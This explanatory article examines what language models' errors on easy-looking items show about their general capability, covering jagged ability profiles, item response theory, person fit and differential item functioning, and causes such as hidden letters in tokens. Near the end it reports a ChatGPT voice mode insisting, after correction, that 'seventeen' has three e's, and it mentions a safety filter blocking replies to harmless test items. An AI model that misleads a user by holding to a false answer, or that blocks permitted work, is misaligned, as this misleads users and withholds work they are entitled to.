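# What the errors of large language models show about their general capability

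## What is an error profile, and what could it be evidence of?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer questions and write software, and many recent models also interpret pictures. Researchers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or small tasks called items. A model's total score is the share of items it gets right. Its error profile is the pattern of which items it fails, how it fails them, and how often. The error profiles of current models strike most people as odd because the models solve some research problems but fail some tasks that most adults find easy. Researchers disagree about what this pattern is evidence of.

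Two results from the same week show the contrast for one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its frontier model for the hardest projects. On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point of a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers already had a randomised algorithm that fast and a non-random one that was very slightly slower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that closing this gap had been a major open problem for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention",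 and describe their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

A day later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 items meant to be easy for people. One item shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies fail both. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 18 models in the main comparison, answering correctly on 97.8% of single tries, with about 73 wrong answers in 3,264. The items come in families of four near-copies, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that the model would answer all four items correctly on four tries each in 92.4% of families.

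That is a low error rate. People working without calculators or search got 90.8% on the items they tried, one from each family, so the model's total is if anything better than a person's. The benchmark also over-represents errors by design, since at least one model on an earlier panel had already failed each item. The distribution of the remaining errors still needs explaining, because a system that supplied the ideas for a decades-old open problem gets some pictures wrong that a person typically works out in about a minute.

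### How a model produces an answer

Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, and gives the model a numerical code for each. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of the random draw, the same model can get the same item right on one try and wrong on the next, which is why Kelly and colleagues ran every item six times.

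A model that must answer at once can do only a limited amount of computation. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing intermediate steps before the answer, and developers train them further to use those steps well.

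How much working a model writes depends partly on a setting, which affects its errors even on easy items. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 204 tokens of working per try at its highest setting and 14 at its low setting. The estimated share of families with no errors was 92.4% at the highest setting and 74.3% at the low one. An error profile therefore describes a model under particular conditions, and "the model fails this item" is shorthand for "the model fails this item under these conditions."

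### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished what a system does in a test from what it is able to do. For language models, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because they panic.

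An error is a failure of performance, which may or may not come from a lack of competence. Researchers disagree about how readily to infer one from the other when a machine makes the error.

### Three senses of "general capability"

People who argue over whether errors count against a model's general capability often mean different things by "general capability". Some mean the model's average performance across many kinds of task. Others mean how even its performance is from one kind of task to the next. Psychologists who study intelligence tests usually mean a common cause of scores on many different tests, which makes people who do well on one tend to do well on the others.

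The scores below are invented. Suppose a typical adult would get 60 on each of the four tests, so that the columns are comparable.

| Invented model | Arithmetic | Logic | Counting objects | Reading charts | Average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

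Models A and B have the same average score but differ greatly in how even their scores are across the tests. A and C are equally even, but C scores lower on every test. The average also depends on which tests were chosen. Without the two picture tests, B's average is twenty points higher than A's.

A common cause would show up in how scores vary from one model to another, so no single row can reveal it. Across these four models, the correlation between arithmetic and object counting is exactly zero, so a model's arithmetic score does not help predict its counting score. The result is different for a group made up of B, D and a new model E that scores 80, 80, 40 and 40. All three have very uneven scores, yet they rank in the same order on every test, and a single number per model is enough to reproduce all of its scores. Glaring weaknesses therefore do not refute a strong common dimension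 (psychologists call it a general factor), because the two can coexist.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

A profile like B's is usually called "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment on knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The frontier is the line between tasks that AI can take over and tasks that it cannot, and Dell'Acqua's team observed that this line does not follow how hard the tasks seem to people. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", and the word caught on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on how coding agents speed up the company's own research, has "the jagged frontier" in its title. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and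 colleagues, 2026) instead uses "ability inversion" for the case in which a model looks strong on advanced tasks but remains unreliable on basic ones.

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers needed much more computation for low-level perception than for high-level reasoning.

Morris and colleagues define jaggedness relative to people, which they acknowledge makes it an anthropocentric concept. No individual is equally good at everything, so they use a population as the baseline. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the population's. A model that falls short of people by the same margin on every task also counts as smooth, and their proposed jaggedness index would give it a score of zero. Jaggedness is thus a relation between two profiles, and either one could be the baseline. Humans would be jagged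 relative to a species that found algebra easier than counting mugs. Calling a model jagged means that its errors fall in unexpected places, and whether those errors also reveal a low level of ability needs a separate argument.

### When an error counts as evidence of low capability

The natural reaction to a miscounted row of mugs is that the system responsible cannot be very bright. With people this is sound reasoning, and it helps to see why. An error is evidence of low capability only so far as it is likelier under low capability than under high. In terms of odds:

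odds of "weak" after the error = odds before × P(error | weak) ÷ P(error | able)

Here P(error | weak) is the probability that a weak test taker makes the error, and P(error | able) is the probability that an able one does. Their ratio is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, even an embarrassing error is no evidence of whether the test taker is weak or able.

The figures in the next table are also invented. They describe one easy-looking item given first to a person and then to a model.

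| Invented figures | Weak ones fail | Able ones fail | An error multiplies the odds of "weak" by | A correct answer multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 1% | 50 | about 0.5 |
| Model | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose that before the test, the person and the model each had a one in ten chance of being weak. After one error, that probability rises to about 85% for the person but only about 14% for the model. It would take ten such errors on unrelated items, with no successes among them, to shift the odds for the model as much as one error shifts them for the person. The items must be unrelated because ten miscounts that share one source in how the model handles pictures are little more evidence of weakness than a single miscount.

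In the last column, a correct answer cuts the odds that the model is weak to a quarter of what they were, a bigger shift than an error produces. If able models often fail an item and weak ones nearly always do, a correct answer is stronger evidence about a model's ability than an error is.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on two probabilities, which somebody has to measure for real models. Examiners can compare a person's results with those of the many others who took the same test, and the nearest equivalent for a model is the record of other models. The figures from Kelly and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model, failed 31.3% of single tries, against 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If an unlabelled answer came from one of these two models, learning that it is wrong raises the odds that it came from the small one about fourteenfold.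 That is fairly good evidence, though the figure may be inflated because the panel used to select the items included the small model's predecessor.

Errors on easy items can apparently distinguish a small model from a leading one and still be useless for ranking the leading models. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, failed 4.4% of tries, and its mid-tier model, Gemini 4 Neon, failed 3.2%. A wrong answer is therefore very slight evidence, if any, that the flagship produced it, and the difference is within the margin of error.

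Neither probability has a value until "low capability" is defined, and the same error can be strong or weak evidence depending on which of the three senses is used. Suppose a model solves open research problems but miscounts mugs. The miscount is strong evidence that the model's abilities are uneven by human standards, since an evenly able system at that level would almost never make that mistake. It is very weak evidence about the model's average level, and one error by one model is almost no evidence about whether a common cause lies behind the scores of many models.

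Much of the dispute over strange errors is about how likely a highly capable model would be to make them, which we can't estimate from experience with people. Those who treat a bizarre error as strong evidence against a model's capability assume that a highly capable model would seldom make it, while those who dismiss the error assume that such a model might well make it.

### What else could explain an error

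Suppose a model looks at the picture of mugs and answers five. Its general capability might be low, or it might be weak in one skill, such as telling partly hidden objects apart, and good at everything that does not need that skill.

The obstacle may also lie in the test. The question asks about mugs "in the forefront", and a model that counts well could draw the line between front and back differently from the person who wrote the answer key. Other obstacles have nothing to do with the item. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the reply on 1.6% of tries by its model Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly and colleagues scored those tries as failures because, they argued, a model should not refuse such harmless tasks. That rule is reasonable for measuring reliability, but a blocked reply is not evidence that the model cannot count. Marking can also go wrong. When the same researchers had a second model re-examine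 the wrong answers, it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible.

Finally there is chance. The model draws its tokens at random, and this may have been an unlucky draw.

A single wrong answer fits all of these explanations equally well. Fang and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmark scores in general, which they call descriptive but not diagnostic, because a failure on a reasoning task might come from the reasoning, from memory or attention, or from poor coordination among them. But the explanations predict different results on further tests. If the error was bad luck, it should usually disappear when the model tries again. If it came from an obstacle in the test, it should disappear once someone rewords the question or corrects the answer key. A gap in one skill should cause errors on other pictures with overlapping objects but not affect arithmetic or logic.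 Low general capability should cause failures on tasks that have nothing to do with mugs or pictures.

The explanations can also be true together. A model that is poor at separating overlapping objects might still get this picture right in four out of six tries. This weakness would then explain the failure rate, and chance would explain which two tries failed.

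## Are the questions that people find hard also hard for language models?

When a pupil gets 16 of 22 chemistry questions right, a teacher who knows the test can make a fair guess at which six the pupil missed, because pupils tend to get the same questions wrong. For the same reason, the teacher can use the score to predict how the pupil would do on similar questions outside the test. If language models get different questions wrong than people do, a model's score of 16 out of 22 doesn't support either inference.

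Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, have several ways of checking whether a test taker tends to find the same questions hard as other people do. They use these checks to detect cheating, careless answers and unfair questions. Researchers have now applied the checks to language models.

### The assumption behind a test score

Item response theory is a family of formulas for the probability that a given test taker answers a given item correctly. In the two-parameter version, one of three that Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fit to the answers of language models, the formula is:

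P(X_ij = 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a_j × (θ_i − b_j)))

X_ij is 1 if test taker i gets item j right and 0 if not. The test taker's ability, θ_i (theta), and the item's difficulty, b_j, are on the same scale, so someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of getting the item right. The item's discrimination, a_j, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point.

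Two test takers with abilities of 1 and −1 have chances of 73% and 27% of correctly answering an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. If the item's discrimination is 2, their chances are 88% and 12%, so the item distinguishes them better. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses, which matters in multiple-choice tests.

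The subscripts reflect the assumption that ability depends only on the test taker and difficulty only on the item, so an item cannot be hard for one kind of test taker and easy for another kind of the same ability. In the Rasch model, the order of difficulty is the same for every test taker. When discrimination varies between items, the order can shift somewhat between weak and strong test takers, but two test takers of equal ability still have the same chance of answering any given item correctly.

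### Comparing difficulty item by item

The most direct check is to measure how hard each question is for people and, separately, for models, then correlate the two measures. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compares how difficult test questions are for people and for 18 openly available models. It used 549 multiple-choice questions in reading, US history and economics from a national assessment of American pupils, and 504 reading questions for learners of English. Each model had to answer immediately with a letter, and the researchers used the probability it gave to the correct letter to measure how easy the question was for that model. The models matched people most closely on the lowest level of the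 English learners' questions, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for less than a third of the variation in difficulty. Correlations were weaker on most other sets of questions, and larger models did not clearly match people better. On some fourth-grade history questions, the correlation was significantly negative for several models, meaning that they tended to give the correct answer a higher probability when pupils found the question harder.

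These figures are a best case in that Säuberli and colleagues first adjusted the spread of each model's probabilities to match the human answers. But they are also unfair to current models, because none of the 18 models tested could write out any working.

Buhl (2025), in *The answer may vary*, compared five models with clinical fellows (doctors in specialist training). Each model answered each of 60 anaesthesiology questions 100 times. The fellows averaged 57% and the models between 58% and 85%. For three models, the difficulty of the questions correlated with their difficulty for the fellows at 0.28 to 0.29. The two highest-scoring models showed no correlation, and Buhl suggests that as models improve, their performance may become less useful for predicting which questions people find hard.

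That may be right, but 60 items are too few to show it. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.28 runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.50, so the difference between the three models and the other two may be noise. There is also a ceiling effect, because a model that scores 85% misses the equivalent of nine items out of 60, which leaves little variation for human difficulty to explain.

A larger comparison avoids the first of these weaknesses. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5, on 4,183 items from the US medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, the American university entrance test. The difficulty of every item had been measured on real students. The researchers first showed each model the items with their answers and asked how hard students would find them. These judgements correlated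 with the real difficulty at 0.28 on average, from 0.13 for the medical exam to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. The models' judgements agreed more with each other than with the students' results. The models then sat the tests themselves, and the researchers used the Rasch model to estimate each item's difficulty from their right and wrong answers, as if the models were a class of students. These estimates matched the difficulty for students even less well than the judgements had. Many items that were hard for students were trivial for nearly every model.

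Human ratings of difficulty can also fail to predict what models find hard on particular subjects. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French quiz questions rated beginner, intermediate or expert. Across all topics, average model accuracy fell from 60% to 52% to 48% as the level rose. Five French speakers then answered the questions from the six topics on which models did best and the six on which they did worst. On the worst topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. The models' low scores there were inevitable because the topics were chosen for them, but the lack of any decline means that a beginner's question on an unfamiliar topic was no easier for the models than an expert's.

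How hard people find an answer to mark is also a poor guide to how well models mark it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that grade short written answers, found no reliable link between how well two human markers agree on an item and how well a model agrees with the human marks.

### Where the two orders agree

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. It rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it. All the models became less accurate as human difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for one family's results on addition.

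Much of the conflict probably comes from how widely the items vary in difficulty. The additions in that experiment ran from one digit to a hundred, and almost any system that can add will do worse on hundred-digit sums. Exam questions vary much less. Narrowing the range lowers the correlation. For example, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.4 if the items cover only a third of the original spread and the scatter around the trend stays the same. So how hard people find questions can separate those that are very easy for a model from those that are very hard for it, and still be nearly useless for ranking the questions on a single exam.

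Students and models also tend to find the same subjects hard, which fits this explanation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto (2025) scored models on Brazil's national school-leaving exam, using the item parameters that the authorities had estimated from students. Mathematics was the hardest of the four subjects for both students and models, and human sciences were easier for both.

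The better-known result of the *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues is that models made fewer errors on easy items but still made some at almost every level of difficulty, however low. None of the models in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on the simplest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on items up to medium difficulty.

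The study left out models that reason at length before they answer. In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples of the same problem in slightly later models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, but these are anecdotes without an error rate. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of tries on Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of easy items. The best models no longer fail often on easy items, although they still make some errors.

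Recent models also still do worse on some questions that people find hard, as van Noord and Voors (2026) found with Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word*. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, *advocaat* is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and their overall scores ranged from 49.5% to 61%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. Model accuracy generally rose with the number of people who had solved a puzzle, but the gap between the puzzles that nobody solved and the rest was much smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for people. The model was right 72.5% of the time on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, which implies about 93% on the rest. People, by definition, solved none of those 43, and they scored well above half on the rest.

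*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the strongest agreements in the literature, a 2025 study in which GPT-3.5, an old model, reproduced the human order of difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.87. The paper's own experiment gave eight newer model configurations 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had taken, with an instruction to answer as a typical student would. The rank correlation with the students' success rates ranged from 0.00 for one version of Gemini 3.0 Flash to 0.82 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to as much as 0.89 when the prompt described a particular student's strengths and gaps. A model can evidently hold a good deal of information about what students find hard, but reading its score as if it were a student's would be justified only if the model found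 the same things hard itself.

### Two test takers with the same total

A correlation describes a whole group of items. Person fit concerns a single test taker, and asks whether the pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible for someone with that total. Suppose two people each get six out of ten, with the items in order from easiest to hardest:

| Invented test taker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
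|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| Ben | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | 6 |

Anna's answers are what you would expect from her total. Ben's are very strange, and an examiner would wonder whether he had copied the hard answers or misread the opening instructions. A simple measure is the number of pairs of items in which the test taker got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. Anna has no such pairs, while Ben has 24, because each of his four errors pairs with each of his six correct answers. That is the most possible with a total of six.

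Other statistics weight each answer by how surprising it is. A common one, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, describes along with its corrections, adds up the following quantity over all items and divides the sum by its standard deviation:

(X_i − P_i) × ln(P_i ÷ (1 − P_i))

P_i is the chance of success that item response theory predicts for someone of the test taker's ability. If that chance is 90%, a correct answer adds 0.22 to the total and an error subtracts 1.98. If it is 10%, an error adds 0.22 and a correct answer subtracts 1.98. A very low total therefore means the test taker has failed many items that should have been easy, or passed many that should have been too hard.

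Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used person fit to look for students who cheat with chatbots. Their data covered 931 high-school students who took a 22-item chemistry test and over 4,800 applicants who took a 20-item section of a university entrance exam. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took both tests 20 times. The researchers added one chatbot's runs at a time to the human data, as 5% of the test takers, and calculated four person-fit statistics. In all 24 combinations of chatbot, test and statistic, the chatbots fitted the human pattern significantly worse than people did. The chatbots also differed from one another, so there was no single machine pattern to look for.

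The significance level overstates the evidence, since 20 runs of one chatbot are more like one student sitting the test 20 times than 20 students. Still, three models from three companies misfitted on two unrelated tests. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) reports a compatible result for older models. The study divided Brazilian exam candidates into eight groups by social and economic background, and the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model trained on Portuguese did not resemble those of any group.

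### Finding the items responsible

Person fit can show that a pattern of answers is odd without showing which items make it odd. Differential item functioning analysis is a method for finding those items. Test makers developed it to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics item whose difficult wording penalises second-language speakers who know the mathematics.

For each item on the test, the analyst adds up every test taker's score on all the other items, then matches members of the two groups who have the same score, such as students and chatbots that each got 15 of the other 21 items right. If the matched groups are equally able, they should do about equally well on the remaining item. If 80% of the matched students get it right but only 50% of the matched chatbots do, the item is harder for chatbots than expected from their general level. Comparing raw success rates would not be enough,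 because one group might be better at everything.

Logistic regression carries out the matching for all scores at once:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β0 + β1 × R + β2 × G + β3 × (R × G)

P is the chance of getting the item right, R is the score on the other items, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. The analyst estimates the four β values from the data. If β2 and β3 are both zero, only ability matters and the item works the same way for both groups. If β2 is not zero, one group has an advantage at a given score. If β3 is not zero, that advantage can grow, shrink or reverse as scores rise.

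Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied this to the same chemistry test and to a 40-item version of the entrance exam section. They used six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, with the newer ones including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each took the tests 20 times. The method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items, four in favour of chatbots and six in favour of students. On the entrance exam it flagged ten of 40, with six in favour of chatbots. The raw success rates on a few of the flagged chemistry items show how large the differences were:

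| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Favours, at equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: diagrams of solutions | 91.8% | 47.9% | students |
| 15: volumes of reacting gases | 78.3% | 36.5% | students |
| 16: concentration over several steps | 42.9% | 91.7% | chatbots |
| 17: conservation of mass | 48.4% | 97.9% | chatbots |
| Average of all 22 items | 71% | 76% | |

The students and chatbots have similar average success rates on this test, but their success rates on the 22 individual items are almost uncorrelated (about −0.07). Knowing which questions the students found hard would therefore not help predict which ones these chatbots missed.

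Two chemistry experts looked for what the flagged items had in common. The chatbots did relatively well on items whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions, such as the belief that table salt consists of separate atoms. They did relatively badly on items that relied on an incomplete diagram, subtle wording or a long chain of calculations. These patterns are tentative, because the experts already knew which group each item favoured and did not examine unflagged items for comparison.

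The statistical result is better supported. Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with a random group of students in place of the chatbots, so any flagged item was a false alarm. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test it was mostly stable, but it falsely flagged three items in at least eight runs each, and one of those three was among the ten items flagged in the real comparison. An alternative technique, the Mantel–Haenszel test, raised false alarms on many more items, 34 of the 40 on the entrance exam and 16 of the 22 on the chemistry test.

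A deeper problem is that the matching treats a student and a chatbot with equal scores on the other items as equally able. If nearly half of those items favour one side or the other, it isn't very clear what "equally able" means. The method works best when only a few items favour one side, which is not the case in the chemistry test. The chatbots are also a mixed group, with the older ones scoring well below the newer ones.

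The order of difficulty is not entirely stable among models either, as it depends partly on the language of the questions. Dhar and colleagues tested about a hundred small and mid-sized models on the same 250 mathematics word problems in 11 languages and the same 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. They ranked the questions by estimated difficulty in each language and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the mathematics problems W was 0.54, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between two languages. For the general-knowledge questions it ranged from 0.51 to 0.66, depending on the subject. Rankings were more similar in related languages, with a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu.

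Some items kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across most of the range. An analysis of differential item functioning confirmed that the instability came from particular items rather than whole languages. The arithmetic in a word problem is the same in Telugu as in French, so part of an item's difficulty for a model must come from how the text presents it. Dhar and colleagues had no human answers, and a translation can make an item harder for people too, so their result does not show that models are more sensitive to language than people are.

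### Do two test takers make the same errors?

Person fit and differential item functioning both measure models against a human norm. Error consistency can instead be calculated for any two test takers, human or machine, who have answered the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to find out whether two equally accurate systems also fail on the same inputs.

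Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because two good test takers agree most of the time whatever their errors. Suppose two of them each get 90% of 100 items right, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. That makes 82% agreement by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

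If the two agree on 82 items, kappa is 0. If five of each one's ten errors fall on the same items, they disagree on the ten items that only one of them missed. They then agree on 90 items, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If they miss exactly the same ten items, kappa is 1.

Geirhos and colleagues studied programs that sort pictures into categories, not language models. In one experiment, people and programs classified 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard program of the time. A program with a brain-inspired design also had a kappa of 0.07 with people, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The two programs therefore agreed with each other about which pictures were hard much more than people agreed with each other, and they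 barely agreed with people. More accurate programs agreed more with people on plain silhouettes, but not on these pictures.

A kappa near zero is good evidence that two systems work in different ways, because systems that used the same method should tend to fail on the same inputs. A high kappa is weaker evidence that they work the same way, because different methods can share a weakness. Kappa is also less reliable when the systems make few errors, as the best models of 2026 do on easy benchmarks. Two models that each get 98% of 544 items right make about eleven errors each, and by chance they would usually share none, so one or two shared errors can change kappa considerably.

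### What a model's score on a human test means

A model's score counts correct answers as accurately as a person's does. The chatbots did answer 76% of the chemistry items correctly. But conclusions that this score would support about a student can be wrong when applied to a chatbot.

Only one student in twelve gets item 6 on that test wrong, so missing it is a fair sign that a student is weak in chemistry. More than half of the chatbot runs missed it. The likelihood ratio, P(error | weak) ÷ P(error | able), can't exceed 1 ÷ P(error | able), because P(error | weak) can't exceed 1. If able test takers missed item 6 at their group's average rate, an error would multiply the odds of weakness by at most 12 for a student and by less than 2 for a chatbot. Able test takers in both groups presumably miss it less often than average, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates, but the gap between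 them is large.

The same reasoning applies when a model answers a hard question correctly. Only 43% of students solved item 16, so a correct answer from a student suggests an above-average grasp of the subject. A correct answer from a chatbot suggests much less, because 92% of the chatbot runs got it right. People who dismiss a model for failing an easy item or admire it for passing a hard one are judging it by what humans find difficult.

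Comparisons with the human population have a similar weakness. Zhou, Liu and colleagues cite work that puts strong models between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American pupils in mathematics and reading. A pupil at that level would almost never fail the easiest items, so a teacher could safely skip them, but a model still has to be tested on them. Researchers can avoid human norms by estimating difficulty from the answers of many models, or by rating items according to the abilities they require. However, a scale built from models' answers shows how a model compares with other models, and the order of items on it may change with the language of the test.

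This makes a model's score depend heavily on which items the test happens to include, but it doesn't make the score systematically too high or too low. Without the six chemistry items that favour students, the chatbots average 86% on the remaining 16 and the students 66%. Removing the four items that favour chatbots instead puts the students slightly ahead, at 77% to 74%.

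## What makes a language model fail at a task that looks easy?

A statistical analysis can show that chatbots do unexpectedly badly on a particular chemistry question without showing why. Researchers know more about the causes of several famous failures. They used what they knew about how models are built and trained to predict where errors would occur, then ran experiments to test these predictions.

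The explanations differ a lot in what they imply about other tasks. If a model miscounts letters because its input doesn't contain individual letters, the error isn't evidence about its ability in chemistry, but if it miscounts because it favours numbers that are common in text, the same bias could make a chemistry answer wrong too.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

The best-known example is counting the r's in "strawberry", where even the largest models used to answer two. The usual explanation is that models receive tokens instead of letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The numerical code for "berry" doesn't indicate that it contains two r's. A model can learn this only from its training text, and it has to learn it many times over, because a capital letter, a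 space or a bracket can change where the word is split. Sixteen ways of writing "strawberry" used 22 different tokens in total.

To test the explanation, Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same text in the same order, but added spelling information to every token code in one model. This raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model ever wrote a word backwards correctly. Hidden spelling therefore caused some of the errors, but most remained after the spelling information was added.

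Large models had mostly learned to spell by 2023. When McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, both got over 99% right. Models were worse at counting letters. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found that seven models from GPT-4o's generation or earlier averaged 77% when counting how many times a letter occurs in a word. Success had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average) and a moderate negative correlation with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when the models had to give a letter's position in a word. In that task, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

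Some letter-counting errors arise after a model has extracted the letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined small open models that had to give a count of one, two or three immediately. Most did about as well as guessing. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could read off information about the correct count, and the paper traced part of the failure to components in the last layers that lowered the correct answer's probability. The classifier's success doesn't show that the models used this information, because a network can contain information it never uses. Several of the models also answered "1" to nearly everything, so they may not have worked out the right count and then suppressed it.

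Language models still sometimes miscount letters. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode wrongly insists that "seventeen" has three e's. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran an older model, not GPT-6. The assistant had just spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, so even here the error can't be fully explained by letters being hidden from the model.

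Stronger models have a different weakness that also depends on the form of the input. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. They propose that a model keeps its place by finding an earlier stretch of text that matches what it has just written, rather than by counting positions, and then writes whatever came next there. In a repetitive string many stretches match, so the model can jump to the wrong one.

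This explanation rests on an experiment in which Wen and colleagues repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped symbols at random. The more symbols they flipped, the fewer exact repeats remained and the better the models copied, although a messier string would be harder for a person. They also built small models that track positions by row and column. After training on copying, these models could copy strings far longer than any in that training, while their scores on common-sense questions were about the same as those of ordinary models. That is good evidence that the ability to copy such strings can change without much effect on other abilities.

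### Likely answers displace correct ones

A language model learns first of all to predict text, and McCoy and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that this should bias it towards likely text even when likelihood is irrelevant. They put the argument in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the correct reading fits the coded letters 90 times better than a rival does. If the two are equally common as English, the correct reading wins by 90 to 1. If the rival is 1,000 times more common, the rival wins by about 11 to 1. This bias arises only when the model is somewhat uncertain about the code, because a model that understood the code perfectly would give the rival a fit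 of zero, however common it was. On this account, a model need not literally calculate the two factors, but it should behave somewhat as if it did.

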